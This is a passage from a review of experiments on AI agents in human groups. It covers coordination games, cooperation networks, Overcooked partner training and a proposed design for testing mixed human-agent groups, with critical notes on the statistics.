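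An agent's behavior after an agreement probably matters too. GPT-5.2 was about as willing to start cooperating as the cooperative agents of Wang and colleagues, yet people treated it much better than those agents, relative to how they treated a human partner. One important difference is that the cooperative agents kept cooperating whatever people did, while GPT-5.2 stayed for the whole game and usually answered defection with defection. This made keeping an agreement in the participant's interest as well. The models, countries and rules also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of retaliation. The bots in the 2019 experiment punished repeated defection too, and people still cooperated less once they knew they were playing with a bot. Those bots could not explain themselves, which suggests that retaliation works better when people know in advance to expect it.

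Who benefits may also explain the results on group size. In the game of Mutzner and colleagues, each contributed token costs its giver 0.625 tokens and gives 0.375 to each of the other three members. If one of those three is a machine, the other two people receive 0.75 tokens in total. If all three are machines, no other person benefits. A person who cares only about human earnings would therefore have a reason to contribute to the first group but not to the second, whether or not individual contributions are visible.

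By the same reasoning, a human beneficiary should have little effect in long games with a partner that retaliates, because cooperating already benefits the participant. Telling people that an AI might be acting for a person had no clear effect in the bargaining game of Godazgar and colleagues, but bargainers compete for a fixed number of points. Nobody has yet varied the beneficiary in a repeated game where both sides can gain from cooperating.

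## How agents alter coordination among the people around them

Most of the experiments on pairs and small groups measured how people treated a machine partner. In a larger network, a machine can also change how people deal with one another, including people who have no link to it. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) provides the best-known early evidence, from an experiment that added simple bots to the colouring task of Kearns and colleagues.

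### Three bots in a colouring game

Each network had 20 nodes, and players could use only the three colours it required. As in the earlier experiment, they had five minutes to remove every conflict (a link between two nodes of the same colour). They saw only their neighbours' colours and earned more the sooner they finished. In games with bots, bots replaced three of the people, and the other 17 did not know.

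Every 1.5 seconds, a bot switched to the least common colour among its neighbours, unless it already had that colour. Some bots ignored this rule 10% or 30% of the time and picked one of the three colours at random. The bots occupied the nodes with the most neighbours, the nodes with the fewest, or random nodes.

People on their own solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. The paper's supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, gives the results for the games with bots, 20 for each combination:

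| Position of the bots | No random moves | 10% random moves | 30% random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most neighbours | 12 solved, 170.6 s | 17 solved, 103.1 s | 10 solved, 298.1 s |
| Random | 9 solved, over 300 s | 11 solved, 269.1 s | 10 solved, 297.3 s |
| Fewest neighbours | 10 solved, 267.2 s | 13 solved, 159.3 s | 14 solved, 70.6 s |

Only the well-connected bots that made 10% of their moves at random significantly reduced the median solution time, by 55.6% (*p* = 0.015). They helped about as much as fixing three central nodes at colours taken from a known solution, although the bots knew only their neighbours' colours.

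The *p*-value of 0.015 is the lowest of nine comparisons and would not be significant after a strict correction for making that many. In an analysis that adjusts for how many solutions each network had, it falls to 0.005, which would just be significant after the same correction. The number of solutions ranged from 6 to 13,824 because the software generated a new network for every game. Chance differences between the networks may also explain why a different condition, poorly connected bots with 30% random moves, has the lowest median in the table. Six of the 20 games in that condition remained unsolved, and its results did not differ significantly from those of people alone.

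There is better evidence for making bots somewhat random than for putting them in a particular position. Across all positions, games with bots that made 10% of their moves at random finished at about 1.7 times the rate of games with bots that never moved at random (95% interval 1.1 to 2.8). Position had no significant effect by itself.

### How a random move frees a stuck group

*Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) describes the smallest network that can get stuck when players have two colours. Two central players, P and Q, are neighbours. P has two other neighbours, A and B, and Q has two others, C and D.

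Suppose P and Q are both red and the outer four are blue. The only conflict is between P and Q. If P turned blue, it would clash with A and B instead, so it stays red, and Q stays red for the same reason. The outer players have no conflict and no reason to move. Nobody can improve their own position, yet the network has a solution, which the players can reach if C makes a mistake:

| Step | A | B | P | Q | C | D | Conflicts |
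|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is stuck | blue | blue | red | red | blue | blue | P–Q |
| C turns red at random | blue | blue | red | red | red | blue | P–Q, Q–C |
| Q turns blue, going from two conflicts to one | blue | blue | red | blue | red | blue | Q–D |
| D turns red | blue | blue | red | blue | red | red | none |

C's move makes the colouring worse and gives Q a reason to change. If C moves again before Q does, C may return to blue, so the group may need several random moves to get unstuck.

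Jones and colleagues checked every starting position and order of play and found that players who never move at random get stuck in this network with probability 29/120, or 24%. They then supposed that each player has a probability *ρ* of being someone who sometimes moves at random. One such player anywhere is enough to free the network eventually. If these players move at random only when they have a conflict, though, the outer four are no help, and P or Q must be one of them. The chances of staying stuck are approximately

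$$\frac{29}{120}(1-\rho)^6 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{29}{120}(1-\rho)^2.$$

With *ρ* = 0.15, the share of bots in the colouring experiment, these are 9% and 17%. When only a few players are willing to move at random, it helps if they do so even when they see nothing wrong. With three colours, the smallest structures that trap players are larger and more complicated, so these figures do not apply to the experiment.

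Too much randomness stops the group from settling. When a bot picks a colour at random, it picks its current colour a third of the time. Three bots that each move randomly 10% of the time therefore make at least one random colour change in about 19% of their 1.5-second steps. If they move randomly 30% of the time, they do so in about 49% of steps. A change by a bot with six or more neighbours can create several conflicts at once, which may be why the noisiest bots did badly in central positions.

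### Effects beyond the bots' neighbours

The bots also changed how people played. In all-human games, people chose a colour that increased their own conflicts at about 4% of opportunities. Central bots that never moved at random led people to make such choices less often and stay in deadlocks longer. When bots made 10% of their moves at random, well-connected people made more of these choices and poorly connected people made fewer. At 30%, even people at the edge of the network became erratic.

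With the 10% bots, deadlocks took up less time even on links between two people with no bot neighbours. But this measure totals deadlock time over the whole game, so it falls automatically when games end sooner. The change in people's choices is better evidence of an indirect effect, because that analysis accounted for the length of the game. Shirado and Christakis suggest that the bots taught people, but they did not test whether people kept their new habits after the bots had gone.

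Another 340 people played on the same networks with the 10% bots clearly marked. These groups took about 153 seconds, compared with 103 when the bots were unmarked. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.435), but 20 games per condition are too few to rule out a substantial effect of labelling. One player in the games with marked bots reported changing colour continually so that the bots could resolve conflicts with their other neighbours.

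People were less satisfied with their neighbours when these included bots that moved at random more often. They preferred bots that never moved at random, even though groups did better with bots that did so 10% of the time.

### Why extra movement did not help in the cluster game

Takko and colleagues' agents also made groups more active, yet the mixed groups scored fewer points. One reason may be that those groups had no deadlock to break. Without bots, people failed a third of the colouring games but won all four cluster games they played in 2018. This explanation would fit the colouring results, where the bots helped most on networks with few solutions and less where the task was easy.

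Mistakes were also much easier to correct in the colouring game. A player who chose a bad colour could change it a second later without anyone's consent, and a bot could make 200 decisions in five minutes. In the cluster game, undoing a swap required another request and another acceptance, so players could spend much of the remaining game repairing a broken cluster.

The two kinds of agent also had different aims. Between random moves, the colouring bots reduced conflicts, which was what the group needed. The cluster agents were still following a rule fitted to a different reward, and they made up half of the players rather than 15%. Because the experiments differ in all these ways at once, they cannot show which difference mattered most. But even in the colouring game, groups whose central bots made 30% of their moves at random solved only half of their games, so more random movement did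 not always help.

### Agents that change who is linked to whom

An agent can also affect people by changing whom they interact with. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) tested this with groups of 16 people in a 30-round public goods game. Each round, a person either paid 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents (cooperating) or paid nothing (defecting). The software then gave a few people the chance to make or break a link.

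In most conditions, each person also had one bot as a neighbour. The bots used only local information about who had just cooperated or defected. Some simply played the game, while others offered their neighbour an extra chance to change a link with another person. The neighbour could ignore the offer. With eight groups per condition, cooperation changed as follows:

| What the bots offered | First round | Last round |
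|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change to a random link | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| The chance to cut a link to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The groups in the last row happened to start low, which exaggerates their rise, but they also finished well above the average starting rate of 68.2%. Bots made little difference when they offered no links and either always cooperated or copied their neighbour's last move.

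The payoffs help explain why two well-meant offers had opposite effects. Not counting the bot, a cooperator with five neighbours, three of whom cooperate, pays 25 cents and receives 30, a gain of 5 cents. Cutting a link to a defector saves 5 cents and doubles that gain. Adding a defector as a neighbour costs 5 cents and eliminates it. The bots offered everyone, including defectors, links to cooperators, and defectors earned another 10 cents a round from each cooperator they joined.

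A single bot with five links also raised cooperation compared with groups that had no bot. It left defectors and joined cooperators, then offered those cooperators the chance to cut links to defecting neighbours. Once a cooperator had no defecting neighbours left, the bot offered them a link to another cooperator. By the end, more than half of its interventions were offers of new links. Such offers had done harm when bots made them to everybody from the start. In the first experiment, cutting links to defectors also worked when people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them.

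*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that did not play the game and could affect cooperation only by recommending links for people to make or break. People could refuse. Before each set of recommendations, the planner observed the whole network and everyone's latest choice. The researchers trained it by trial and error on simulated players fitted to human decisions, then tested it in 15-round games with the same payoffs and 16 people per group.

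Cooperation averaged 69.5% at the start across all conditions. By the end it was 77.7% with the planner, 57.0% with random recommendations and 42.8% when the network never changed. With a rule-based planner modelled on the 2020 bots, which separated cooperators from defectors, it ended at 61.2%, far below the 79.4% in the earlier experiment. Cutting off defectors therefore does not work equally well in every version of the game.

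The trained planner was more lenient. It nearly always recommended links between cooperators, and it recommended that defectors drop their links to each other. Early in the game it often connected defectors to cooperators, but later it protected cooperators more. Defectors ended up with a few neighbours, almost all of them cooperators, while cooperators had many neighbours and could tolerate a few defectors among them.

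This seems to contradict the 2020 result, in which links to cooperators drove cooperation down, but the bots in that study did nothing to separate defectors from each other. In the 2020 data, people cooperated more when a larger share of their neighbours did, and less when they had many neighbours. The planner put defectors in small, cooperative neighbourhoods, where people are most likely to change their minds.

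McKee and colleagues tested this explanation by writing a simple rule that imitated the planner's leniency. The probability that it recommended cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector rose from 4.8% in the first round to 72.2% in the last. The rule worked about as well as the planner. Cooperation fell sharply under two other rules that created at least as many links as the planner but ignored who had cooperated. Defectors never earned less on average than cooperators under the trained planner, so a financial penalty for defecting cannot explain its success.

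### Agreeing on words for the same shape

In the colouring game, every solution was equally good, so a group that agreed faster did better. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which groups could agree on very different things. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired 24 players at random and showed them all the same abstract figure, made of flat geometric pieces. Each player described it in one English sentence, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The score determined their pay.

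Between none and 18 of the players were agents run by Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a language model that can process images. People knew that some partners might be AI, but not which or how many. Chen and colleagues measured consensus as the average similarity between the final descriptions of all 276 possible pairs of players:

| Agents | Consensus | Pairs of people | Person–agent pairs | Pairs of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
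| 0 (0%) | 0.695 | 276 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.751 | 210 | 63 | 3 |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.534 | 120 | 128 | 28 |
| 12 (50%) | 0.594 | 66 | 144 | 66 |
| 18 (75%) | 0.725 | 15 | 108 | 153 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help people agree, a moderate number hinder agreement, and a large number produce a strong consensus of their own. But the number of participants implies that they ran only one group for each proportion of agents, so their significance tests cannot account for chance differences between groups.

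The mix of pairs would also produce a dip even if people and agents did not influence each other. Suppose that two players of the same kind always score 0.8 and a person and an agent always score 0.4. The average would be 0.71 with three agents, 0.61 with eight, 0.59 with twelve and 0.64 with eighteen. The mix of pairs cannot explain why the group with three agents beat the all-human group, or why the lowest score came with eight agents instead of twelve. But the 0.725 in the last row is weak evidence of agreement among people, because more than half of the pairs in that group were two agents, and the agents described the figure similarly from the start.

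The type of agent may matter as much as the number. In another group with eight agents, where the agents used a smaller model, consensus reached 0.725, compared with 0.534 with the larger model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's less consistent wording, which gave people less to follow. When they instructed the larger model to stick to its own wording, consensus fell by a further 9.6%. Each of these results also comes from one group.

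The best share of agents may also depend on whether the goal is cooperation or consensus. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) finds that an intermediate share best promotes cooperation in a mathematical model of social dilemmas, but consensus in the description game was weakest at intermediate shares.

### Whose words the group adopted

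In groups with eight or more agents, people shifted towards the agents' original descriptions of the figure more than the agents shifted towards theirs. In groups with three agents, the agents appeared to shift more than the people did, but there were too few agents to be sure.

The content of the descriptions also changed with the number of agents. In the group with three agents, common words included "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with eighteen used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Another language model rated each description from 0 to 1 on how far it compared the figure to something in the real world. The average over the last five rounds was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with eighteen.

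Those averages include the agents' own sentences, so some of the drop comes from having more agents. But if the six people in the second group had still used comparisons at the rate of 0.80, they alone would have raised its average to 0.20, so they must have largely stopped using them too. Descriptions of the figure as doing something, such as sitting, disappeared.

The people who adopted this language did not particularly like it, and afterwards they agreed less with their group's final description when there were eighteen agents than when there were three. In groups where agents were at most half of the players, people were also less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. But they were guessing the author from the text, so they may have attributed descriptions to AI because they already disliked them. This reluctance seemed to disappear with eighteen agents,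 though that result rests on only six people. Across all the groups, people were more willing to adopt descriptions close to what everyone else was writing, so agents that write alike can lead people to adopt their wording by making it the norm.

Chen and colleagues' experiment shows stronger agreement with three agents, measured mainly by how similar the descriptions were in the last round. They write that a few agents also accelerate agreement, but the experiment does not show this because they do not compare how many rounds each group took to settle. They do report that people and agents borrowed more from their partners in the first 20 rounds and repeated themselves more in the last 20.

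The experiment also does not establish which group's description was better. Chen and colleagues argue, based on earlier research into how people refer to such figures, that geometric descriptions are harder for newcomers to adopt. The game rewarded only similarity, so a useless sentence would have earned the maximum score if both partners had written it. Researchers could test the descriptions by asking people who had not played to use them to pick out the figure from several similar ones.

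## Designing and testing agents for mixed groups

In these experiments, the cluster agents copied recorded human choices, the voting-game agents predicted people's answers and then made the most profitable offer, and the colouring bots followed a rule that Shirado and Christakis wrote by hand. Developers can also use self-play, in which a program improves by playing with copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best people at Go, but it can also produce agents that are poor partners.

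### Why practice with copies makes a poor partner

Practice with copies of itself does not prepare a program for the mistakes people make, which help it when the person is an opponent but hurt it when the person is a partner. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) show this with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the program picks a move that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and a human mistake raises its score to 7. In the cooperative game, it picks a move that earns 8 points if its partner also plays perfectly, but a human mistake leaves both with 1.

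The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two players share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers used about 16 recorded games between people in each kitchen to build two models that imitated human play. They used one as a training partner for a new agent and kept the other for testing. The new agent learned by trial and error how to play alongside its humanlike partner, rather than by imitating people.

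Self-play agents did very well with their own copies and much worse with the test model, while the agent trained with a human model did better. Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its advantage was statistically significant (*p* ≤ 0.01). However, the test had 224 residual degrees of freedom, so its data points must have been games instead of people, and the result probably overstates the certainty.

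Self-play agents in a ring-shaped kitchen kept walking in one direction, repeatedly colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other. *PopGen* (2026) reports similar rigidity with scripted partners. When the partner filled the pot but never started it, a self-play agent fetched an average of 22 dishes per game and never served a soup.

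Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the human model had helped only by making training more varied. They doubted this, but suggested that an agent trained in many different kitchens might cope with people even without human data. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that varied kitchens help but that varied partners matter too. They trained several agents by self-play across thousands of generated kitchens and saved early versions of each as less skilled partners. They then trained a final agent with all of these partners. It also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does.

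The final agent learned to adjust to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was well trained, and in another pot if not, so that at least one soup would start cooking. In a test with 73 people, it scored higher than five other agents, and people rated it the most adaptable. Four of those agents had trained in the kitchens used for the test, while the final agent had never seen them. A good partner can therefore be trained without human data. Such data might still help, but the test could not measure this because none of the six agents had trained with a model of people.

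*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training with deliberately imperfect partners. In a test with 40 people, the resulting agents scored higher and collided with their partners less often per delivery.

All of these tests paired one person with one agent. Sheng and Paleja (2026) point out in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that with a second person, an agent must adapt to each person's habits without disrupting how the two people have begun to work together. They trained an agent to steer its team towards patterns of play that had scored well in simulation, and report that it improved team performance. Their test had 30 participants in teams of two people and one agent, which makes only 15 independent teams if the pairs stayed together. They believe it was the first such test in Overcooked.

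### Learning norms from a road crossing

Varied training can make an agent flexible, but its designers may still not know what people expect from a partner. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, tried to state those expectations. In their game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both approach the same crossing point. The players can change only their speed. Each starts with 50 points and loses some for time spent speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crosses first gains 50 points. If they collide, the vehicle's player ends with −100 points and the pedestrian's with −150.

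Yang and colleagues recruited 96 adults and divided them into groups of three. In each trial, two members of the group played each other while the third played a simple program, and nobody knew which opponent they had. This produced 3,456 games between people, lasting about six seconds each. The researchers compared successful games with failed ones and identified three principles.

The first is that the outcome should become predictable early. A neural network estimated the chances that the pedestrian would cross first, that the vehicle would, or that they would collide. The uncertainty at any moment is the entropy of these three probabilities:

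$$h = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Three equal chances give an entropy of 1.58 bits, while chances of 90%, 8% and 2% give 0.54 bits. Entropy fell quickly in the best games but stayed high until late in games that ended in a collision.

Another principle is that the players' priorities should complement each other. The researchers gave each player an angle based on both players' progress,

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{self}}}\right),$$

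which is near 0° for someone who presses ahead and near 90° for someone who gives way. The two angles add up to about 90° when one player goes and the other yields. The total is lower when both press ahead and higher when both hold back.

Players should recognise who has the advantage. A player who started closer or faster usually crossed first. The vehicle crossed first more often when starting conditions were equal, and it also had less to lose from a collision.

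These measures describe how people moved, but not why. A distracted player who fails to speed up gets the same angle as a considerate one. Participants' pay also depended on their final rank, so they could gain by lowering a rival's score. Yang and colleagues left competitive motives out of their measure because they assumed the game did not reward such motives.

### What the norms added

The researchers then wrote the principles into instructions for five language models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Llama-4-Maverick, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite. Each model took over from a person at 6,924 points in the recorded games and played for two seconds against a recording that could not react. With only a neutral task description, the DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama models had a higher estimated collision risk than people and were no more likely to cross first. With the principles,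 their risk fell below the human level, and they remained as likely as people to cross first.

The language models were too slow to play people in real time, so the researchers trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under four sets of instructions. Another 24 people each played 18 games with each network, believing that they were in the same kind of experiment as the original groups. With the norm-based network, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with the neutral one and 43% higher than in the games between people. People averaged 68 points with it. Combining that figure with the reported percentages gives the other averages, to within about two points:

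| Instructions behind the agent | Agent | Human partner | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the three principles | 52 | 68 | 120 |
| Put avoiding collisions first | 47 | 60 | 107 |
| Infer the other player's intention, then act | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| No agent (two people) | – | 42 each | 84 |

People who played with the norm-based agent gained more than the agent did. The table also shows why an agent's own score is a poor measure of how good a partner it is. The agent that inferred intentions earned about as much as the one that put avoiding collisions first, but its human partners earned only about half as much as the other agent's partners.

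Most of the improvement over the neutral instructions came from caution, because just telling the model to avoid collisions achieved about 89% of the best combined score. A collision turns a typical 120-point game into a loss of 250. A difference of 10 percentage points in the collision rate would therefore change the average score by 37 points, about as much as the gap between the norm-based agent and pairs of people. That gap also comes from comparing 24 people with 96 others from an earlier experiment. Each of the 24 played with all four agents, so someone who had collided with a reckless one might have been more careful with later ones.

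Yang and colleagues also trained agents to copy recorded human games. Agents that copied only the best games did worse than those that copied a wider range, probably because the best games contained few examples of recovering from a clash. None of the copying agents did as well as the norm-based one, but this comparison used games between programs, so it does not show how well people would do when playing with these agents.

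Recognising which player has the advantage mattered most when an agent played with a copy of itself. Two identical agents in a symmetrical position will both go or both wait unless something distinguishes them. A mixed group with many copies of one agent could have the same problem, even if each copy works well with people.

### Efficiency and risk in the Block Dilemma

In the road game, the safest agreement was also profitable. Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, studied the Block Dilemma, a game where players could earn more by taking a risk. Two players take turns choosing from nine blocks until each has three. If a player's blocks share a colour, share a shape or have nothing in common, the player earns the blocks' total value. Otherwise, the player loses a quarter of that value.

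The squares are worth the most. If the players want to share fairly, they earn the most when one takes the squares and the other the triangles, and they swap in the next round. They can also settle for safer sets that give both a moderate amount every round. Alternating earns them more on average, but one player has to let the other have the squares first and trust them to swap.

Let *s* be the safe payoff, *h* the payoff for squares and *l* the payoff for triangles. Giving up the squares costs *s* − *l* now and gains *h* − *s* in the next round if the partner reciprocates. If the players otherwise return to the safe outcome, the offer is worth making when the chance *q* that the partner reciprocates satisfies

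$$q > \frac{s-l}{h-s}.$$

With invented payoffs of 6 for the safe sets, 10 for the squares and 4 for the triangles, *q* must exceed one half. If a failed offer can start a fight, *q* must be higher.

The machine players used S#, a version of the S++ algorithm from the 2019 disclosure experiment that can also talk. S# does not weigh this risk. In round *t*, it considers only the strategies whose potential payoff *ρ* reaches its current target *α*:

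$$E(t) = \{e_j : \rho_j(t) \ge \alpha(t)\}.$$

With the invented payoffs and a target of 7, the agent would consider alternating (which averages 7) or always taking the squares (10), but not the safe sets (6). Its target falls only after the more ambitious strategies have failed, which takes time in a 15-round game.

Whiting and colleagues first had 20 pairs of people play. None of the 10 pairs who could not communicate alternated. They mostly chose safe sets and earned $0.67 per person per round. Pairs who could communicate often alternated and earned $1.08. In simulations with 40 pairs of S# programs per condition, the programs often learned to alternate even without communication. They almost never chose the safe sets, and one program dominated the other more often than one person dominated the other in the human pairs.

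Forty-five people then played with a robot controlled by S#. When the robot gave no signals, they cooperated in only about a quarter of rounds, and 3 of 12 people alternated with it for at least two rounds in a row. People playing with people and robots playing with robots had each found a workable solution, but the two solutions were incompatible.

Cooperation rose when the robot announced its plans, but the division of earnings remained unfair. People's earnings increased from $0.46 to $0.76 a round, and the robot's from $0.76 to $1.04. In 12 of the 22 games where it could announce plans, the robot proposed that it should always have the squares. Only four people made the equivalent demand.

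To test whether people were reacting to the robot itself, the researchers had 10 people play, without communication, against a person who secretly followed S#'s instructions. These pairs fought significantly more than ordinary pairs (*p* = 0.014), and the participants earned about half as much. They also cooperated less, though this difference was less certain (*p* = 0.087). S#'s strategy was therefore enough to cause much of the trouble, even when people thought they were playing with a person.

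A designer could make the agent accept the safe outcome when people prefer it, or have it explain the efficient one. Whiting and colleagues also consider modelling human behaviour and finding the best response to it, as in Overcooked, but warn that such an agent may miss chances to lead people to a better outcome. An agent could start with the safe sets and then offer its partner the squares once to test for reciprocity, and it would lose little if the partner did not reciprocate. Nobody in these experiments tried that strategy.

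### Can simulated players replace people?

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers often test agents on simulated people first. Simulations have a mixed record. Agents sped up the cluster game in simulations, but not with real people. In Overcooked, the type of agent that did better with Carroll and colleagues' human model also did better with real people, but the model exaggerated its advantage, probably because people learned to work around a rigid partner and the model could not. Zhang and colleagues' new agent also came first with both simulated and real partners. Models fitted to human play in the same game have therefore been better at identifying the best agent than at predicting how much it will help.

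Language models are appealing substitutes because they need no data from the game. Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, tested them in a stag hunt on a grid of 25 squares. Two hunters earn 5 points each if they catch a stag together, and either can catch a hare alone for 1 point. The researchers asked the models which animal to hunt in 15 positions that 30 people and two expert judges had already seen.

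Cohen's kappa was used to measure agreement with the experts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.60 and Mixtral 8x22B scored 0.58, but people scored only 0.07. The two models were therefore good substitutes for the experts but poor ones for ordinary players. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly answered "stag" regardless of the position.

Telling the larger models to be risk-averse or risk-seeking changed their choices, which produced a range of behaviour somewhat like that among people. The variation came from the instructions, because the models ran at a temperature of zero, a setting that removes randomness from their answers. But researchers would need to know how common each attitude is among people before they could simulate a group this way.

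In a further test, 10 new people played nine rounds each with a scripted partner, and the models played in the same environment. Justus and Baber conclude that the models moved much as the people did, but they compared selected paths by eye, without a numerical measure. They list a direct comparison of the models with people as future work. Both larger models date from 2024, so newer ones might do better or worse.

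### Stable groups that should fall apart

Researchers who simulate whole groups also have to decide what each group is worth. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six agents form teams to answer questions. Two agents used GPT-4 (0125-preview), two used Claude 3 Opus and two used Llama 3 70B Instruct, all from 2024. In each round, the agents said whether they wanted to change teams, and one of them could move. A run counted as stable if it reached a point where no agent wanted to change teams.

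In 2,400 runs across six conditions, the way the researchers asked the question strongly affected how often stable groupings formed. Direct questions led to them in 41.8% of runs, requests for general step-by-step reasoning in 58.4%, and instructions to compare the teams' skills, expected results and coordination costs in 73.2%.

Guo and colleagues estimated each agent's ability in mathematics, factual knowledge and logic from samples of 100 questions per subject. They assumed that a team is as good at each subject as its best member, and that coordination costs rise with size. If *c*ᵢₖ is agent *i*'s ability in subject *k*, the value of team *S* is

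$$v(S) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\max_{i\in S} c_{ik} - 0.15\,|S|^{1.3},$$

and the members divide it equally.

With the published ability values, this formula gives agents less in any team than they would earn alone. An agent alone earns between 0.51 and 0.57. Even a pair with the highest ability in all three subjects would be worth only 0.76 − 0.37 = 0.39, or about 0.20 each, and larger teams yield less. The only stable grouping is therefore six agents on their own, yet the average team in the simulations had 2.1 members. The 73.2% therefore measures how often the models stopped requesting moves, not stability under the game's own payoffs.

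Stability also fell to 41.5% when the researchers raised the temperature from 0 to 1, and to 57.2% when they used ten agents instead of six. No people took part in the simulations, and temperature has no obvious human equivalent, so these percentages give little basis for predicting how often groups of people, or mixed groups, would settle.

### Whom does a language model choose?

In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude Haiku 4.5 chooses partners. They gave the model a task and descriptions of six possible partners, and told it that all six had identical abilities and differed only in personality. Five were each high in a different trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism), and the sixth was balanced.

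In 150 trials where the model had no assigned personality, it chose the conscientious partner 68.7% of the time, the open one 22.0% and the neurotic one 9.3%. For creative tasks, it always chose the open partner. In another 225 trials, the researchers gave the choosing model one of the five personalities, and it picked a partner like itself 11.1% of the time, below the 16.7% expected from random choice. It never chose the agreeable partner in the 375 trials.

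The earlier preferences are a better comparison than random choice, however. If assigned personalities had made no difference, those preferences would have led to a similar partner in 20% of trials: (68.7 + 22.0 + 9.3 + 0 + 0)/5. Nearly all of the drop to 11.1% came from conscientious models, which chose a conscientious partner only 28.9% of the time. They often picked an open or neurotic partner instead, typically to add a skill they lacked. The result is therefore stronger evidence about conscientious models than about a general dislike of similar partners.

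Wang and colleagues contrast these choices with research showing that people tend to associate with others like themselves and that agreeable teams often perform somewhat better. But the study did not give people the same descriptions to choose from, and people hiring for a task might also ignore agreeableness. The agreeable partner's description included a warning that the partner was reluctant to disagree, which may have made the model less likely to choose it. The study used one model and 15 tasks, and it did not test whether the chosen partners did better work.

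A simulated player would also have to change its choices with experience, as people do. In the experiments with disclosed bots, people's preferences reversed within ten rounds. A model that reads each description afresh has no experience to learn from, so these trials cannot show how its choices would change with experience.

### A test plan for a mixed group

The following plan is inferred from the strengths and gaps of these experiments, none of which followed all of it. Researchers first test the agents with simulated partners, including scripted ones that do only part of the task, to catch agents that wait at the wrong pot or never stop fetching dishes. They then record what the simulations predict before any people play, so that a failed prediction is easy to recognise.

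The main experiment could have 24 players in each group, half of them agents. The researchers would compare two kinds of agent behavior, such as seeking the safe outcome and seeking the efficient one. For each kind, they would tell some groups which players are agents and leave the others uninformed. This would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the behavior without lying about any individual player. Additional groups, some with no agents and some with three, would show whether the effect depends on the number of agents.

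If the same people play in several group compositions, half of the groups should start with agents and half without. Otherwise, the effects of practice and tiredness could be mistaken for effects of the agents. A final set of rounds without agents would show whether people keep any new habits.

Researchers should fix the number of rounds in advance and include enough for people to learn. Ten may be too few, since competition from bots reduced human candidates' earnings only in the 18-round version of the partner-choice experiment. Researchers should also report results for early and late rounds separately, because an agent that confuses people at first may still be a good partner later.

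Researchers should measure what each member receives as well as the group's total output, because a group average would hide differences between members. In the Block Dilemma, the robot's announcements raised both players' earnings but left the robot well ahead. In the road game, two agents with similar scores left their human partners with very different scores.

The number of groups matters more than the number of players. Suppose each player contributes one average score, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.1. A group of 24 then carries as much information as

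$$\frac{24}{1 + 23 \times 0.1} = 7.3$$

independent players. Doubling the group to 48 raises this only to 8.4, and no group of any size can exceed 10. Two separate groups of 24 provide 14.5.

If half of the 24 players are agents, the other 12 are people who together provide as much information as 12/(1 + 11 × 0.1) = 5.7 independent people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at the 5% threshold, researchers need about 63 independent people, or 11 groups, on each side of a comparison. Both kinds of conduct appear with and without disclosure, so researchers can use the same groups for both comparisons. Six groups in each of the four conditions would be enough, for a total of 24 groups and 288 people.

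Testing whether disclosure affects one kind of conduct more than the other takes about four times as many groups, if the difference between the two effects is also half a standard deviation. The correlation within groups is a guess until the researchers run a pilot. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the 12 people in each group would provide only as much information as 2.8 independent people, and the study would need twice as many groups.
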